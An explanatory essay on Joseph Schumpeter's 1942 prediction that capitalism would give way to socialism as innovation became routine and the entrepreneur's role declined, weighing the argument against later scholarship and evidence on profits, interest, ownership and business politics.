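# Schumpeter's prediction that capitalism would give way to socialism through the decline of the entrepreneur

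## What did Schumpeter predict?

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the Austrian-born economist Joseph Schumpeter predicted that capitalism would decline because of its own success and that socialism would probably replace it. He argued that large firms were turning innovation into routine office work, so the entrepreneur, who pushes new products and methods into use, would matter less and less. The class of business owners relies on successful entrepreneurs for its profits and new members, so it would lose income and standing as the entrepreneur's role shrank. It would then be unable to defend private ownership of industry, and few others would want to. Control of production would pass to a public authority.

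Schumpeter predicted that capitalism would end because growth would weaken the people and institutions that had produced it. Many people in the 1930s also expected capitalism to end, but mostly through economic breakdown. Schumpeter thought they were wrong about the economics and expected output to go on growing.

### Schumpeter and his book

Schumpeter (1883–1950) came from a small town in Moravia, then part of Austria-Hungary, where his father manufactured textiles. He studied economics in Vienna under Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk and got to know several Marxists who later led the socialist movement. Although he was a firm conservative, the Social Democrats asked him in 1919 to become finance minister of the new Austrian republic. He held the post for little more than half a year. He then joined a Vienna bank, made a small fortune as an investor, lost it in 1924, and went back to university teaching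 at Bonn. He taught at Harvard from 1932 until his death.

Schumpeter held the central idea of the 1942 book long before the Depression. In his introduction to a later printing, the sociologist Richard Swedberg traces it to articles from Schumpeter's years in banking, in which he argued that bureaucratic managers would replace entrepreneurs and that shareholding would weaken the sense of property. Schumpeter also wrote in the English edition (1934) of his first famous book, *The Theory of Economic Development*, that the entrepreneur's importance "must diminish" as more of economic life becomes calculable.

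Schumpeter meant *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* to be a short popular work, finished in a few months, but it took about four years. The first edition came out in the autumn of 1942. The second, with a preface dated July 1946, appeared in 1947 and added a chapter on the consequences of the war. The third, in 1950, included a preface from 1949 and "The March into Socialism", an address that he gave to the American Economic Association on 30 December 1949 and was still writing up the evening before he died. He left the original argument unchanged in the later editions, so the prefaces and the address are the places to look for his second thoughts.

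### The terms of the argument

An *entrepreneur*, in Schumpeter's sense, is anyone who carries out an innovation against resistance. The resistance can be as mild as a bank refusing a loan or customers refusing to buy, or as severe as a physical attack. The word describes a function, which many kinds of people can perform. A salaried manager is an entrepreneur while she talks a reluctant board into building a railway, but a factory owner who runs the business as his father did is not. In *The Theory of Economic Development*, Schumpeter added that people stop being entrepreneurs once they have built up their business and settled down to running it, which is why entrepreneurs do not form a social class. He also distinguished entrepreneurs from capitalists, who put up the money and bear the risk.

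*Innovation* means putting a new product, method of production, market, source of supply or form of organisation into economic use. *Invention* is only thinking of it. A chemist who discovers a dye has made an invention; innovation starts when somebody finds the money, builds the plant and gets cloth makers to buy the dye. Many innovations need no scientific discovery. Schumpeter's examples range from railways and electric power to making a success of a new kind of sausage.

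Schumpeter's theory of profit depends on a contrast with a *stationary economy*, one that repeats itself year after year without innovation. Such an economy can still adjust in small steps, but these don't add up to an innovation, just as adding mail coaches, he observed, never produces a railway. Suppose that every baker in a town sells a loaf for 10 cents and that each loaf costs 10 cents to make, including a wage for the baker's own work, so nobody earns a profit. Then one baker installs a new oven that cuts her cost to 7 cents. While the price stays at 10, she earns 3 cents a loaf above her wage. As other bakers copy the oven, competition pushes the price down towards 7 and the surplus disappears. This temporary surplus is *entrepreneurial profit*. It doesn't arise in a stationary economy, because no baker there installs a new oven.

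Schumpeter held that interest would vanish there too, because he thought borrowers ultimately paid it out of entrepreneurial profit. *Creative Destruction Meets Financial Instability* (Burlamaqui, 2025) quotes his description of interest as a "tax on entrepreneurial profit". He defined profit more narrowly than an accountant would, as the gain from successfully introducing something new, and this was the gain he expected to "crumble". When an economist objected that sales effort would always earn a return, Schumpeter replied in the 1946 preface that he counted that return among the wages of management.

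*Creative destruction* is Schumpeter's name for the process in which new products, methods and firms displace old ones. The railway ruined the coach operators, and its builders were generally not former coach owners. The business historian Thomas McCraw, in *The Creative Destroyer*, stresses how this changes the ordinary picture of competition. A coach line that could survive a rival charging a penny less could not survive the railway.

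Schumpeter defined *socialism* as a society in which a central authority controls the means of production and production itself. A ministry of production, rather than prospective owners and their bankers, would decide whether to build a new steelworks. Such a society could be democratic or despotic, equal or unequal, and its plant managers could keep a good deal of freedom. In his 1976 introduction to Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, the sociologist Tom Bottomore complained that few socialists would recognise themselves in this definition, since their movement had always cared most about equality and self-government. That is a fair criticism of how the definition describes socialism, but its narrowness makes the prediction easier to test, because one can find out who controls investment and production in a country.

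### The argument in five steps

1. **Innovation becomes routine.** Teams of trained specialists turn out new products and methods to order, and make them work in predictable ways.

2. **The entrepreneur's function shrinks.** Firms can calculate what once took a flash of insight, and customers who are used to novelty no longer resist it much. Committees can do what used to need an unusually forceful person.

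3. **Profits and the standing of the bourgeoisie go.** The bourgeoisie is the class of business owners, financiers and their families. Families that leave business drop out of it after a generation or two, and successful entrepreneurs replace them. Without entrepreneurs that renewal stops, and the income of the class falls eventually to the wages of administrators, apart from some leftover monopoly gains that linger for a while.

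4. **Political and moral support for private property fails.** The aristocrats who once governed on behalf of the bourgeoisie have gone. Intellectuals grow hostile, shareholders feel little attachment to factories they have never seen, and business people themselves stop believing in the system.

5. **Socialism becomes both possible and likely.** Salaried officials already run large-scale industry, so a public authority can take it over without having to build an administration from nothing, and hardly anyone is left who will fight to prevent it.

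Schumpeter's prediction does not require growth to stop. He began with a thought experiment in which people's wants are fully satisfied and technology is perfect. Entrepreneurs would then have nothing left to do, like generals in a world sure of permanent peace. Profit and interest would fall towards zero, and a "very sober type" of socialism would come about almost by itself. He considered this scenario irrelevant to the foreseeable future, but argued that mechanised progress would have nearly the same social effect as an end to progress. He compared entrepreneurs to medieval knights, who lost their position even though wars continued, because other people had learned to fight in other ways.

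The steps are also less tightly linked than a numbered list makes them look. Schumpeter summed up his case in the 1949 address with four reasons, only one of which concerned the declining function of the business class. The others were the spread of calculating habits of mind, the growth of a hostile political and intellectual class, and the fading of capitalist values. McCraw reconstructs the case for capitalism's decline in seventeen steps without mentioning routine innovation. So the loss of political support has causes of its own. Capitalism could lose its defenders even if innovation stayed personal and risky, and innovation could become routine in a society that still protected private property. Whether innovation can become routine, whether capitalism would fall if it did, and whether socialism would follow are therefore separate questions.

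### How strong the claim is

Schumpeter asks in the book whether capitalism can survive and answers, "No. I do not think it can." He then calls this opinion "completely uninteresting", because only the facts and arguments behind it count as science. He says these can only show tendencies, meaning what would happen if present forces kept working as they had and nothing else intruded, and that "inevitability" can never mean more than that.

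In the 1942 preface, Schumpeter wrote without qualification that socialism would "inevitably emerge" from the decomposition of capitalism. Bottomore contrasts that sentence with the 1949 address, which calls socialism only "a likely heir apparent", and concludes that Schumpeter had softened his prophecy. Schumpeter's position changed less than this contrast suggests, because he had already called socialism the "heir apparent" in the opening pages of the main argument in 1942, on the same page as his warning about inevitability. The 1949 address restated that passage, which was more careful than the preface.

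Schumpeter set no date for the end of capitalism. He conceded that competition was still strong, that enterprise was still active and that the middle class was still a political power. For forecasting over any short period, these facts might matter more than the slow underlying tendency, and "in these things", he added, "a century is a 'short run'". He also calculated that if output available for consumption grew by 2 per cent a year from 1928, it would reach about 2.7 times its starting level by 1978, and average income per head would roughly double, from $650 to $1,300. He thought the 1930s might or might not turn out to be the last gasp of capitalism, and he saw no purely economic reason why it should not have another successful run.

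He also left open whether socialism would arrive through gradual bureaucratisation or revolution, and he did not claim to know whether it would last. In the 1949 address he listed ways the tendency could fail to produce socialism. Outside events might intervene, as war did in Russia, where no competent observer before 1914 could have foreseen Lenin's system. The same tendencies might lead somewhere else, such as an economy run by trade unions or a society organised on Catholic social teaching. Or the movement might "stick" halfway, with farmers and small businesses left in private hands. He did not think a halt very likely, because he expected governments to respond to failed socialisation with more socialisation.

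Schumpeter's clearest statement about the entrepreneur is in a footnote to the book's 1949 preface, where he replied to criticism from the economist John Jewkes. He wrote that the entrepreneur's function was "bound to become obsolescent" and that he had not meant it was "actually obsolete anywhere by now". An obsolescent function is going out of use but is not yet gone, so the existence of a famous entrepreneur in 1949, or in any later year, does not refute him.

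Schumpeter predicted socialism without wishing for it, and said he preferred "other cultural patterns" to the socialist one. He wrote in 1942 that a doctor who predicts a patient's death does not desire it. Four years later, he answered the charge of defeatism by comparing his prediction to a report that a ship is sinking. The crew can respond by sitting down to drink or by rushing to the pumps.

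### What would count as a failed prediction

Schumpeter gave no date and attached many provisos to his forecast, so capitalism's survival to any particular year does not contradict it. But his claim that the tendencies were already visible can be tested. He wrote that the entrepreneur's function was losing importance and was "bound to lose it at an accelerating rate". If, after many decades of organised research, new products still depend as heavily as before on particular people who force them through against resistance, then the thesis that the entrepreneur is becoming obsolete has failed, however many laboratories large firms have built. This holds even if those people now work inside large organisations. Burlamaqui points out that Schumpeter sometimes treated entrepreneurship as something that could take place within a corporation or even a state, and a manager who pushes an innovation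 through a large company against resistance is still doing the entrepreneur's work.

The claim about the bourgeoisie would be wrong if innovators kept earning large temporary profits and founding new fortunes. It would also be wrong if innovation became routine but the owners kept their income and influence, because Schumpeter thought the leftover monopoly gains could last only "for some time".

Whether socialism has arrived must be judged by Schumpeter's own definition. In 1949 he described a heavily taxed and regulated capitalism, run largely in the interest of labour, and said that its indefinite survival would not contradict his thesis, because capitalism meant a whole civilisation, "of inequality and of the family fortune". Taken literally, that would let him claim success wherever business paid high taxes. But he also declined to call such policies socialist, and he was right, because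 socialism has not arrived if private owners and their lenders still decide what to build. If private ownership regained ground for a generation or so, that might be one of the setbacks he allowed for. A lasting shift of industry from public to private control would count against his prediction if it happened in the rich countries, where the tendencies he described should be furthest advanced. So would a collapse of capitalism that led to something other than central control. A socialist state that came to power through war in a poor agrarian country would not count in his favour, since by his own account those tendencies had not produced socialism in Russia.

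## Why did he expect innovation to become routine?

Schumpeter gave his reasons in just over three pages at the start of chapter XII of the 1942 book. The chapter opens with a thought experiment about an economy with satisfied wants and perfect technology, which managers could run by routine. If they could also produce improvements by routine, the economy would grow but need entrepreneurs no more than one that stood still. "Progress itself may be mechanized", Schumpeter wrote, and he thought anyone could already see this happening.

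An economy with perfect technology has no innovations left to profit from, but when progress is mechanised, new methods still cut costs and somebody receives the savings. To reach the same result in the second case, Schumpeter had to show both that innovation no longer needs an entrepreneur and that owners cannot keep the profit from it.

### More calculation and less resistance

Schumpeter thought innovation had needed exceptional people because innovators had to act without a familiar routine to guide them and overcome other people's resistance. He believed that only a small part of the population had the confidence and force to do both. He argued that both tasks were becoming easier.

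Schumpeter thought calculation was reducing the need for guesswork. In *The Theory of Economic Development*, he had compared following a customary plan to walking along a road, and carrying out a new one to building a road. Nobody could foresee all the effects of a new enterprise, so the entrepreneur had to pick out the essential facts by intuition, without being able to explain how. By 1942 he thought trained specialists could work out much of this in advance. For example, the founder of a firm that wanted a cheaper dye might once have staked the business on a hunch about a single compound. Now a team of chemists can test a family of compounds, and engineers can estimate what each would cost to make.

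Schumpeter thought people were resisting innovation less as they got used to change. People who see new products all the time will try another without much persuasion, so an innovator needs less strength of will. In his view, resistance to a new thing merely because it is new had "well-nigh vanished already".

He made an exception for people whose interests an innovation threatens, and expected them to keep resisting for as long as capitalism lasted. His example was cheap mass-produced housing, which would require builders to mechanise and give up inefficient methods on site. Sobel and Clemens, in *Can Capitalism Survive?*, quote a similar passage from his *Business Cycles* (1939) about old industries that sometimes try to get new methods banned.

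This is a large exception, because overcoming such resistance is the entrepreneur's job. Engineers can design the factory-made house, but somebody still has to overcome opposition from the people who would lose by it. So on Schumpeter's own account, entrepreneurs would keep some of their work until capitalism ended.

Schumpeter expected committees and offices to replace individuals because he thought specialists' calculations were making judgement less important, while weaker resistance to innovation was making willpower less important. His argument requires both changes to go a long way. If specialists could calculate everything but threatened firms still fought each innovation, someone forceful would have to push it through. If nobody resisted but calculation failed, firms would still depend on people with unusual judgement about which untried idea to back.

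### Napoleon and the medieval knight

Schumpeter illustrated the change with military history. Up to the Napoleonic Wars, he wrote, generals won battles in person. Napoleon's troops had to feel his presence on the field, and much depended on his decisions there. A victorious general earned prestige, which Schumpeter treated as the military counterpart of profit. Modern commanders rely on specialised office work that makes results easier to calculate. The leading man, in Schumpeter's words, "is becoming just another office worker", and the army can often replace him without much difficulty.

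He had explained the idea behind this comparison in a 1928 handbook entry on the entrepreneur. *Entrepreneurs "from within"?* (Guichardaz and Pénin, 2021) quotes him as saying that leaders are needed only when something new has to be done. An army that never met a new situation would still need a chain of command, with somebody at the top, but it would not need leaders. The same would be true of a firm whose research department had a procedure for every new product.

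Schumpeter compared the entrepreneur to the medieval knight. Knights trained all their lives for a kind of fighting that depended on individual skill, and that skill became the basis of a ruling class. Once warfare was mechanised, a soldier could still do well, but his success no longer helped give soldiers as a group lasting leadership of society. Schumpeter expected the same in business, where the head of a research department might have an excellent career without founding a family fortune or raising the standing of business owners in general.

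The comparisons do answer one objection, that entrepreneurs must still matter because the economy still produces new things. Wars continued after knights stopped mattering, and innovation could likewise continue after entrepreneurs stopped mattering.

But the comparisons do not show that innovation can carry on without entrepreneurs. Careful staff work does not make a battle predictable, because the enemy has a staff too, and a firm that plans a new product faces rivals who are planning theirs. Schumpeter had made the opposite point in *The Theory of Economic Development*, where he compared the entrepreneur to a commander who must act before all the information is in. Yet on the same page, he wrote that better calculation had already made commanders less important and would do the same to entrepreneurs. Whether calculation can replace a commander's judgement is itself in dispute, so the comparison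 cannot settle whether it can replace an entrepreneur's.

The knights are also a poor example of a class that fell as soon as it lost its function, because, as Schumpeter remarked a few pages later, they easily became courtiers, administrators, diplomats and officers of a new type. Their prestige outlasted the conditions that had produced it. He thought business people had no comparable prestige and could not survive in the same way. That may be right, but it is a claim about politics and does not follow from how firms innovate.

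### How the profit would disappear

Suppose a firm spends 1 million developing a cheaper process. The process saves it 6 million before imitators catch up, so the firm keeps 5 million. This is entrepreneurial profit. Like the baker's profit from her new oven, it disappears once other firms copy the process and the price falls. Kurz (2012), in *Schumpeter's New Combinations*, points out that firms still using the old process were only breaking even before, so they now make losses and must modernise or close. The innovator has earned its 5 million in the meantime because the others did not know how to make the process work, or did not believe it would.

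Now suppose that any trained team can develop an equally good process for 1 million, and that everybody knows it. Other firms no longer wait to see whether the pioneer succeeds. They can see the 5 million in advance and set their own teams to work. If the firms that have such a process share the 6 million equally, each new entrant reduces what the others get:

| Firms with the process | Savings each firm receives | Left after the development cost |
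|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 million | 5 million |
| 2 | 3 million | 2 million |
| 3 | 2 million | 1 million |
| 6 | 1 million | nothing |

A seventh firm would lose money, so entry stops at six. In practice, firms would also cut their prices, passing some of the savings to customers and stopping entry sooner. The chemists and engineers still draw their salaries, which are part of the 1 million, but the owners get nothing beyond their costs. Schumpeter could therefore expect the income of the bourgeoisie to fall towards the wages of administrators even though new processes kept arriving.

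The result requires open entry. If a patent, a secret or control of an essential material keeps rivals out, the firm still spends 1 million and receives 6 million. Routine innovation then strengthens its position, because a reliable team can do the same with the next process. Even if one rival gets in, each firm makes a profit of 2 million.

Schumpeter allowed for this when he wrote of "remnants of quasi-rents and monopoloid gains". A quasi-rent is extra income from equipment or a market position that competitors cannot quickly reproduce, and a monopoloid gain comes from something close to a monopoly. He did not explain why only remnants of such income would be left. In the same paragraph he predicted that giant firms would drive out small and medium-sized ones, which would leave fewer competitors to reduce it.

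Schumpeter could have answered that a few giant firms may compete fiercely, since he believed that new products threaten even a monopolist. That is possible, but then the size of the surplus depends on how many firms can afford a research team and how easily they can enter one another's markets. Routine innovation does not determine either of these, so the gains could be spread among customers or stay with a handful of owners.

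### Would interest disappear too?

The bourgeoisie lives on interest from loans as well as profit, so Schumpeter's conclusion depends on his unusual view that interest would fall towards zero along with entrepreneurial profit.

He based this view on how entrepreneurs get their money. A typical entrepreneur has a plan but no funds, so a bank creates new purchasing power and lends it to him. He uses it to bid workers and materials away from existing firms, and if the plan succeeds, he pays the bank interest out of his profit. In a stationary economy, a firm's receipts all go to wages and land rent, because even the value of a machine goes back to the labour and natural resources used to make it. Firms would have nothing left to pay interest with and no new plans to borrow for.

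Schumpeter's former teacher Böhm-Bawerk attacked this theory in 1913. He believed interest had permanent causes. People value goods today more highly than the same goods in the future, so they want compensation for waiting. Slower methods of production also tend to yield more. Someone who spends a week making a net, for example, will eventually catch more fish than someone who starts at once with bare hands. Neither cause depends on innovation. Kurz quotes Böhm-Bawerk's remark that interest does not require geniuses and can exist "in a world of mediocrity". Böhm-Bawerk also observed that capital keeps earning a return even in long slumps, when there is little innovation.

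Schumpeter replied that people prefer money now because they could lend it and earn interest, so this preference cannot be what creates interest. He also denied that slower methods are always more productive, since an invention can raise output without lengthening production. These are reasonable objections to Böhm-Bawerk's theory, but they do not prove that interest would be zero in a stationary economy. Kurz finds that economists of all schools reject Schumpeter's account of stationary conditions.

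The economist Lionel Robbins raised a different objection in 1930, which Tobón (2009) describes in *Una interpretación crítica sobre el significado de una tasa de interés nula*. Robbins argued that if capital earned nothing, its owners would have no reason to maintain it. They would spend their money on themselves instead of replacing worn-out machines, so output would fall and the economy would not be stationary. Gottfried Haberler supported him in 1951. The objection is strong if people are impatient, but owners who cared as much about next year's consumption as about this year's might go on replacing their machines just to keep consumption steady.

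Paul Samuelson took a middle position in 1943. He thought that interest could be zero, but not merely because innovation had stopped. Tobón counts him as a defender of zero interest against Robbins, while Kurz cites his point that zero interest requires an economy saturated with capital, one with so many machines that another would add only enough to cover the cost of replacing it.

Seed corn illustrates his reasoning. Suppose that 100 bushels of seed produce 110 bushels a year later, after the farmer has paid wages and rent. If the price of corn stays the same, the farmer can borrow the price of 100 bushels and pay up to 10 per cent interest. Interest could be zero only if 100 bushels today cost as much as 110 next year. The price of corn would then have to fall every year, but in a stationary economy prices stay the same. Schumpeter could reply that competition among farmers would raise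 wages and rents until the extra 10 bushels were gone. But that would happen only if people kept supplying seed until it earned them nothing, and Böhm-Bawerk and Robbins denied that they would.

This technical dispute matters to the prediction because, if interest survives without innovation, families with inherited wealth can live on it long after the last entrepreneur has gone. Schumpeter's reason for expecting zero interest applies to an economy that has stopped growing. When progress is mechanised, new processes keep raising output, so firms still have a reason to borrow and the means to repay their lenders. Even if competition removed every entrepreneur's profit, the bourgeoisie might still have income from interest as well as wages.

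### When he came to this view

A hint of the idea appears in the 1911 edition of *The Theory of Economic Development*. By Kurz's account, Schumpeter already expected obstacles to innovation to dwindle as people got used to it, but he concluded that entrepreneurship would spread to more and more people. He later used the same expectation to argue that nobody in particular would need to be an entrepreneur.

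In 1918 Schumpeter published an essay on the "tax state", his name for a state that lives by taxing private incomes. Langlois (2026) quotes him as writing there that society was growing beyond private enterprise in spite of the war, not because of it. In that passage he attributed the change to economic development and a widening "sphere of social sympathy", and did not yet make the argument about research teams.

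That argument appears in a 1920–21 essay on the prospects of socialism, for which Langlois relies on a summary by the historian of economics Alexander Ebner. Schumpeter expected trusts and large corporations to bring the economy under bureaucratic control, and technological progress to become automatic. Organised science would take charge of invention, large firms would routinely put the results into use, and administrators would replace individual entrepreneurs. He also argued that the family was weakening as a motive for building up wealth, a point he took up again in 1942.

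Schumpeter then revised *The Theory of Economic Development* for its second German edition, published in 1926 and translated into English in 1934. The passage on military commanders comes from this edition. In it he also observed that innovation was becoming an internal matter for large combines, whereas previously new people had founded new firms to carry it out. He thought this difference great enough to divide the social history of capitalism into two periods.

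In "The Instability of Capitalism", published in The Economic Journal in September 1928, four years before he moved to Harvard, Schumpeter described two periods of capitalism, competitive and "trustified". In the later period, innovation took place inside existing large firms, on the advice of specialists and largely regardless of who worked there. Sobel and Clemens quote his conclusion that progress was becoming "increasingly impersonal". He added that capitalism would turn into something else, though "not by economic necessity", and that whether to call the result socialism would be a matter of taste.

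### Were there "two Schumpeters"?

Many economists who study technology have instead said that the young Schumpeter admired bold individuals who founded new firms, and that he later came to believe large corporations could innovate without them. Textbooks often call the two positions "Mark I" and "Mark II". Langlois traces this account to the economist Almarin Phillips in 1971.

Richard Nelson wrote in 1977 that Schumpeter had taken back his earlier belief that innovation needs competitive markets. In the same year, Burton Klein contrasted an early Schumpeter who rebelled against determinism with a later one who accepted it. Christopher Freeman offered the fullest explanation in 1982. In the early theory, inventions mostly come from outside the economy, and entrepreneurs choose some of them to develop. In the later theory, large firms run their own laboratories and bring science and the market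 much closer together. Freeman thought Schumpeter changed his emphasis because American corporate research grew so quickly between the wars.

Langlois (2002), in *Schumpeter and the Obsolescence of the Entrepreneur*, tested this story by comparing passages from the two books. In 1934 Schumpeter wrote that the entrepreneur would matter less as more things could be "simply calculated". In 1942 he wrote that what once took a flash of genius could now be "strictly calculated". Schumpeter compared entrepreneurs with military commanders in both books. Langlois also found that Schumpeter still described entrepreneurs in his old way after 1942. He concluded that Schumpeter had distinguished an earlier capitalism from a later one, and that readers had mistaken this for a change in his views.

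Langlois is right that American corporations of the 1930s cannot have given Schumpeter an idea that he had already published in German in the early 1920s. As Langlois accepts, Schumpeter did say much more about large corporations in 1942 than he had before. Freeman's two models are still a useful way to describe two kinds of industry, though they do not describe a change in Schumpeter's views.

Schumpeter changed his theory earlier, between 1911 and 1926. In the first edition he explained innovation by personality, with a few "energetic" people forcing change on a majority who preferred comfort and habit. In the second edition he treated entrepreneurship as a function that anyone might perform for a time. English readers had little chance to notice the change, because the translation followed the later text. In *Schumpeter 1911*, Becker and Knudsen (2002) translated parts of the first edition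 that he had dropped, including half of its final chapter.

Becker and Knudsen (2003), in *The Entrepreneur at a Crucial Juncture in Schumpeter's Work*, see this shift from personality to function in a handbook entry that he published in 1928. According to Langlois, they argue that the shift made it possible for Schumpeter to predict that the entrepreneur would become obsolete. A committee might well perform a function, even if it cannot supply a rare kind of personality. Becker and Knudsen look for the cause of the shift in Schumpeter's private life. Langlois thinks it more likely that Schumpeter was following the sociologist Max Weber, whose way of describing people through ideal types was popular in Germany in the 1920s.

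The new definition makes the thesis easier to state, but it probably came after the thesis, because Schumpeter was already predicting automatic progress in his 1920–21 essay. He may have made the prediction while he still thought of entrepreneurs mainly as a type of person, and then adjusted his definition to fit.

Schumpeter never completely gave up his older idea that innovation depends on exceptional individuals. In a 1927 essay he wrote that people differ in their capacity for leadership as they differ in their ability to sing. Guichardaz and Pénin argue that he attributed real novelty to exceptional individuals until his death, and that he thought too much knowledge and logical skill could get in their way. Erdélyi and Whitley (2019), in *Schumpeterian entrepreneurship as dual mediation between markets and between heterogeneous resources*, also accept that his early and late views are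 consistent, but they think he moved too quickly from theory to history. It makes no difference in economic theory whether a person or an organisation performs the entrepreneur's function, but this doesn't mean that a corporation can actually do what a founder did.

For at least twenty years, Schumpeter believed both that real novelty comes from unusual people acting on intuition and that calculation was making such people unnecessary. These beliefs are consistent only if calculation can eventually do what intuition does, and Langlois denies that it can.

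Schumpeter's prediction also has less support because he had formed the idea by 1921, rather than after observing American laboratories. Langlois connects it mainly with the First World War and Schumpeter's time in the Austrian government. In the pages of chapter XII that make the case, Schumpeter names no laboratory and gives no figures for how often research teams succeed. He relied on a general belief in rationalisation, the spread of calculation and critical reasoning from business into the rest of life, and assumed that it would extend to innovation as well.

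## Why would capitalism fall once entrepreneurs were no longer needed?

An economy in which research teams produced innovations by routine could still have private owners, stock exchanges and family fortunes. Schumpeter needed a second argument, about social classes and politics, to explain why these would disappear. In chapters XI to XIV of the 1942 book, he described five changes that leave private property with more enemies and fewer defenders. Only one of these changes depends on the decline of the entrepreneur.

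| Change | Cause, according to Schumpeter | Would it happen if entrepreneurs stayed important? |
|---|---|---|
| The business class stops renewing itself | Fewer successful entrepreneurs join it | No |
| Nobody governs on its behalf | The rise of capitalism ended the power of the aristocracy | Yes |
| Owners lose their attachment to their firms | Large companies replace owner-managers | Yes, but new founders slow it down |
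| Intellectuals organise hostility to capitalism | Critical reasoning spreads and universities expand | Yes |
| Owners stop saving for their heirs | People apply calculation to family life | Yes |

Langlois rejects the idea that innovation can become routine, but he still thinks Schumpeter was right that a "New Class" of intellectuals and officials would attack the bourgeoisie.

### New members for the business class

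The size of the bourgeoisie depends on how many successful entrepreneurs replace the families that drop out. Suppose a country has 100 leading business families and half drop out each generation. If 50 entrepreneurs join each generation, the class stays the same size. If only 10 join, it shrinks to 60 families, then 40, then 30, and gradually approaches 20. If nobody joins, about a dozen families remain after three generations.

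Schumpeter thought the bourgeoisie would lose respect as well as members, because its standing depended on the people who were running businesses or rising through them. He expected a long transition in which the bourgeoisie might feel "equally unable to die and to live", as he believed the feudal nobility had. In Langlois's reading, entrepreneurs had also protected other property owners by being popular heroes, and that protection ended when the public came to see them as robber barons. Schumpeter wrote that the "true pacemakers of socialism" were the Vanderbilts, Carnegies and Rockefellers, who had built the giant firms, rather than socialist agitators.

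New entrepreneurs have kept appearing, at least among the very rich. In *Family, Education, and Sources of Wealth among the Richest Americans* (2013), Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh studied the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans. The share who were the first generation of their family to run the business behind their fortune rose from about 40 per cent in 1982 to 69 per cent in 2011. Some of them were not entrepreneurs in Schumpeter's sense, because they made their money in finance or property without introducing anything new. But heirs' share of the list fell, when it should have risen if the entrepreneurial class had been running out of new members.

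### Government without aristocrats

Schumpeter believed that business people had hardly ever governed for themselves and that other groups, which he called the protecting strata, had done it for them. Under Louis XIV, wealth from trade and industry increasingly paid for the king, court, army and church, while nobles held the offices of state and looked after business because they lived on its revenue. In nineteenth-century England, the aristocracy lost its last legal privileges but went on running the state, now largely in the interest of manufacturers and merchants.

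Schumpeter thought business people could not replace the aristocracy as rulers, because running a firm does not teach anyone to rule. A medieval lord was used to commanding, and people of every class were used to obeying him. A manufacturer can only point to his economic results, or offer money and threaten to withhold it, and Schumpeter considered these methods greatly overrated in politics. "The stock exchange is a poor substitute for the Holy Grail", he wrote. Yet the rise of capitalism had destroyed the aristocracy's position, along with the villages and craft guilds that might have become conservative strongholds. He compared these institutions to flying buttresses, because they had supported capitalism even while they restricted business.

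Schumpeter knew of exceptions, such as Venice and Genoa, which merchants governed. Merchants also ran the Dutch Republic, though he noted that they handed power to a military leader in almost every emergency. The United States had never had an aristocracy to protect its business class, but he attributed its success to unusually favourable circumstances that were rapidly disappearing.

Events since 1945 count against this part of the argument. American capitalism outlived the circumstances that Schumpeter thought had sheltered it. Japan abolished its peerage in 1947, and Germany lost the eastern estates on which much of the Prussian nobility had lived, yet Japan and West Germany then had two of the fastest-growing capitalist economies in the world. Schumpeter could reply that American troops had taken over the protecting role, which might explain why capitalism survived in those two countries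 in the late 1940s, but not why it survived in the United States.

Business people also defended themselves better than Schumpeter acknowledged. He wrote that they had put up no real resistance to recent American labour laws. But the steel company Jones & Laughlin fought the 1935 law on trade unions all the way to the Supreme Court, where it lost in 1937. Ten years later Congress, with strong support from employers' organisations, cut back union powers in the Taft-Hartley Act. *Brahmin Left Versus Merchant Right* (Gethin, Martínez-Toledano and Piketty, 2021), a study of elections in 21 Western democracies, cites extensive research finding that politicians' beliefs lean towards those of their most privileged constituents. Voters have even chosen business people to lead them, such as Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Donald Trump in the United States.

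The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) why business may not need anyone to govern on its behalf. Private firms decide how many people to hire and where to build. If they expect bad treatment and stop investing, unemployment rises and the government loses votes, so politicians of any party have to keep firms reasonably content. Schumpeter thought short-run thinking worked against capitalism, whose benefits take decades to show. In Lindblom's account it can also protect capitalism, because a fall in investment hurts voters before the next election. This would not stop a government ready to take over investment itself, but that government would first have to stay in power through the slump its plans caused.

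### From factory owners to shareholders

Large firms drive out many smaller ones, and Schumpeter thought the political damage would be the same however well the large firms performed. The owner of a small factory votes, as do the relatives, suppliers and employees who depend on him. He also knows his foremen and influences what they think in a way that a salaried manager from head office does not. As the small owners disappear, fewer people know anyone who owns a business, and private property comes to seem remote.

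Schumpeter thought that hardly anyone in a large firm still felt like an owner. Executives come to think like employees. Large shareholders are one step removed from an owner's work. Small shareholders treat their dividends as a minor source of income and often believe that the company is cheating them, so they tend to become hostile to big business in general. An owner of the old kind would fight for his factory and "die if necessary on its steps", but Schumpeter did not expect anyone to do that for "a mere parcel of shares". He also thought freedom of contract was losing its meaning, since a large company offers thousands of workers the same take-it-or-leave-it terms.

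None of this requires routine innovation. A bold entrepreneur can build the giant firm that ruins the small owners, as Rockefeller did in oil.

Ten years before Schumpeter's book, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means documented the separation of ownership from control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They examined the 200 largest American companies outside finance. In 44 per cent of them, which held 58 per cent of the group's assets, shareholders were so scattered that the managers had effective control. Ownership is less scattered in other advanced capitalist countries. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer looked at the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies. Only 36 per cent of the companies had no shareholder with at least a fifth of the votes, and families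 controlled 30 per cent.

Index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list instead of choosing among them, have made savers more remote from the companies they own than Schumpeter imagined. Someone with a pension in such a fund may own a small share of 500 companies and be unable to name 20 of them. The fund manager casts the shareholder votes. Jan Fichtner, Eelke Heemskerk and Javier Garcia-Bernardo calculated in *Hidden Power of the Big Three?* (2017) that three managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, were together the largest shareholder in 88 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms. Schumpeter described this kind of ownership without attachment. But savers who feel no attachment to a company may still vote against a government that threatens to take its shares, because their pensions depend on them.

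Some founders have moved in the opposite direction by issuing two kinds of share. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder's 10 carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one each. She owns a tenth of the company but has 100 of the 190 votes, so the other shareholders cannot outvote her. Google adopted a structure like this when it first sold shares to the public in 2004, and Mark Zuckerberg has kept a majority of the votes at Meta, formerly Facebook, since 2012. Schumpeter acknowledged that one person or family practically owned some companies, and that family shareholdings still made many executives behave like owners of the old type, but he regarded this as a remnant of the past. Yet some of the world's largest companies, all founded long after his death, have such an owner. In these cases the weakening of property does depend partly on the entrepreneur, because without new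 founders these companies would eventually pass to managers and funds.

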